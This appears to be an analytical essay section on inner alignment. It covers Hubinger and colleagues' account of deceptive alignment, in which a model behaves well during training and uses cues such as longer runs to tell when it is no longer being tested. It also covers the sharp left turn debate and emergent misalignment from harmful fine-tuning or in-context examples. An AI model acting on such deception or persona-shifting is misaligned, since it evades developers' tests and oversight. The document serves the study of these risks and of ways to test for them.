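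However, learning during a run does not by itself give a model an objective that lasts beyond that run. A model whose objective covers only the current run gains nothing by behaving well now so that a later version can act differently. Hubinger and colleagues thought longer-lasting objectives were most likely to develop if the training tasks required planning across runs. Deception also takes computation, since the model must look for opportunities while doing its ordinary work.

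The modelling route can also lead to a good outcome. A model's objective might point to whatever it learns about the base objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call corrigible alignment. Better learning during the run would then help the model pursue the base objective. Corrigible and deceptive models can both read the details of the base objective from the input, so training that favours compact solutions could favour either of them over internalisation. Hubinger and colleagues thought a model that met all three conditions would be more likely to become deceptive than corrigible, but they called their analysis speculative, and an ability to learn from a textbook is not evidence for one outcome over the other.

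### Whether an inner learner would outrun its training

The "sharp left turn" is a predicted jump in AI abilities that alignment methods would not keep up with. People who expect it often compare AI with human evolution. Evolution produced brains that learn within a lifetime, and human abilities then grew far faster than human genes changed. They argue that gradient descent could similarly produce an inner learner that gains abilities much faster than gradient descent can add them.

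Quintin Pope's 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* replies that the human jump in capabilities had a cause that AI development doesn't share. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. Culture let humans pass on part of what they had learned. Even if only one ten-thousandth of it survived, Pope estimated, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. On his account, human progress accelerated because culture preserved learning that would otherwise have been lost, which didn't require any sudden improvement in brains.

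Pope argued that AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, since most of their computation goes into one large training run. His nearest comparison from machine learning was a meta-learning method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner computation and got about the same performance. Pope accepted that other factors may also have contributed to human progress, such as how closely people attend to one another. But he held that any explanation that also requires the huge waste has the same implication for AI.

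Pope's argument is strong for training but weaker for what happens afterwards. When a run ends, a language model with fixed weights loses what it learned during that run, much as an animal species without culture loses what its members learned when they die. If developers found a reliable way to pass useful lessons from millions of runs to later ones, they could recover a great deal of lost learning. The gain might still come gradually, since developers can already save notes and train new models on records of old runs. Pope considered a fast rise in abilities possible if AI systems did AI research or sought out new training data, but he expected a smaller jump than the one in human history.

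Byrnes returned to the dispute in 2025 in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He agreed that human evolution is not a great analogy for AGI but still expected a sharp left turn, which he defined as the point at which AI systems become capable of open-ended autonomous learning. He considered this kind of learning separate from scaling up a model or automating AI research, because people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons in 100,000 years with basically the same brains. His version of the sharp left turn therefore depends on whether a system can keep building new concepts on earlier ones, and the evidence for learning within a run is weakest on this point.

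Even a sudden gain in ability need not make a model less aligned. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes describes an optimistic argument in which a robust motive to be helpful or obedient guides an AI's actions across many situations, including new ones. The pessimistic reply is that the AI may not have such a motive. Good behaviour in the training mazes could not show whether the red-door agent had one, however many mazes it solved.

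### Human values as evidence

The evolution analogy also suggests that a trained model may not share its training objective, since evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception. Pope objected that no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not favour people who valued it. Hubinger and colleagues had made a similar point earlier, that early humans could not have inferred from their senses that DNA existed.

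A model with broad knowledge can have the concept of its training objective. This removes an obstacle that was present in evolution to internalising the objective, but it also makes the objective easier to model. Pope's objection therefore weakens the analogy with evolution without showing whether training will lead to internalisation or modelling.

Pope preferred to compare AI training with learning in a human lifetime. The brain's reward system shapes what people value, but people do not simply try to get as much reward as possible. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them intense pleasure but killed a family member. Pope counted this as a form of inner misalignment, but he was fairly optimistic because people's values still have a lot in common with what they have found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs and later became very powerful would be unlikely to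 eliminate dogs.

This comparison fits Case 1, where the learning rule stays on, and Byrnes did not consider that case safe. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compared a future in which an automatic search designs the learning algorithm and the reward together with one in which people write both. He expected very difficult inner alignment problems in each, and said he had no idea which would make safe AGI easier. The refusal to press the button helps explain why problems would remain even if people wrote both, since they would still have to find out what values the system had learned from that rule and reward.

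The inner alignment problem therefore remains in designs that update their weights during a run, because those updates don't put the learning rule back under human control. Such designs may even add to the problem, because updates meant to store new facts could also change what the system pursues.

### Harmful examples in the context

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. Betley et al. (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by giving malicious advice. This wider misbehaviour did not appear when the training data included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security.

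*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2025) tested whether examples in the context could have the same effect without any change to the weights. The researchers filled the context with harmful answers from one narrow area and then asked about other things. Three leading models gave misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time with 64 examples, and the rate was as high as 58% with 256. When the models reasoned step by step, their written reasoning justified the harmful answer by adopting a reckless or dangerous persona in 67.5% of the misaligned cases.

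These personas suggest that the models used the examples to infer what kind of speaker was answering, much as a model can infer whether a list pairs countries with their capitals or their largest cities. Suppose a model considers three possible advisers. A careful adviser gives bad financial advice 1% of the time. An adviser who is reckless about everything and one who is reckless only about money each give it 90% of the time. Bayes's rule then gives the following probabilities.

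| Bad financial answers seen | Careful | Reckless about everything | Reckless only about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 35% | 49% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 75% | 25% |

More financial examples would rule out the careful adviser, but they could never distinguish between the other two, who behave the same way on financial questions. The model's answer to a medical question would therefore depend on which kind of reckless adviser was more common in its training data. A harmless explanation for the bad answers would add a fourth possibility, which is consistent with the result from the security lesson.

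The real models changed much more slowly than this calculation implies, since most of their answers were still acceptable after 64 examples. Their safety training may have given the careful adviser a much larger advantage, or they may have treated each example as weaker evidence.

The experiment clearly shows a model learning from context in a way that affected its behaviour beyond the subject of the examples. It is weak evidence of a new mesa-objective, because a model can imitate a reckless speaker without pursuing any particular outcome. The examples were also deliberately harmful, and an ordinary chemistry textbook is much less likely to lead a model to adopt a dangerous persona. Long records of an agent's own work may pose a greater risk, because if the agent cuts corners in its first fifty steps, those steps become examples of how to behave in the next one.

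### Testing a model that keeps changing

In a machine learning conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan (2026) discussed a world with many agents that keep learning while in use. She warned that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single base model that stays the same. If every customer's agent changes its own weights, a developer's tests of the original model may not apply to any of them after a few months.

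Her talk also covered how the two kinds of learning could work together. An agent that uses its context to infer the current task can target its weight updates more precisely and so forget less. If agents work this way, a wrong inference during a run could have lasting effects. An agent that mistook careless work for the normal standard might store that standard in its weights, and clearing the context would then not remove it.

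Chan's warning applies less strongly when only the context changes. Every run starts from the weights that the developer tested, and anything the model learns during a run disappears when that run ends. Researchers can also study one fixed set of weights, and a method that finds a dangerous mechanism in those weights will be useful for every copy of the model.

A model's behaviour can change during a run even when its weights are fixed. Afonin and colleagues tested models with up to 256 harmful examples in context. The weights were the same as with no examples, so a test with an empty context would have missed the problem. Hubinger and colleagues listed longer running times and a larger store of memories among the differences that a deceptive model could use to tell that training was over. A model that has been learning for an hour may therefore be further from its test conditions than one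 that has just started, even if the developers have changed nothing.

Notes that pass from one run to the next further weaken the assumption. The weights stay the same, but the model starts each run with a different history, so two customers' agents may behave differently after a year of use. People can read the notes, but a note about a harmless-looking shortcut may not reveal how the model will apply it later. The record of an agent's work could also become too long for anyone to check in full.

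Developers could test for such changes directly. The weights and the text are enough to rebuild a transformer's state, so a tester could stop a run after the model had read a textbook, make many copies and give each one a different test. Repeating this after every chapter would show roughly when a change in behaviour began, and removing individual passages could help find the cause. If a system updates its weights as it reads, the tester would also need to save the weights at each stage, or recreate them from a complete record of the input and the exact update procedure.
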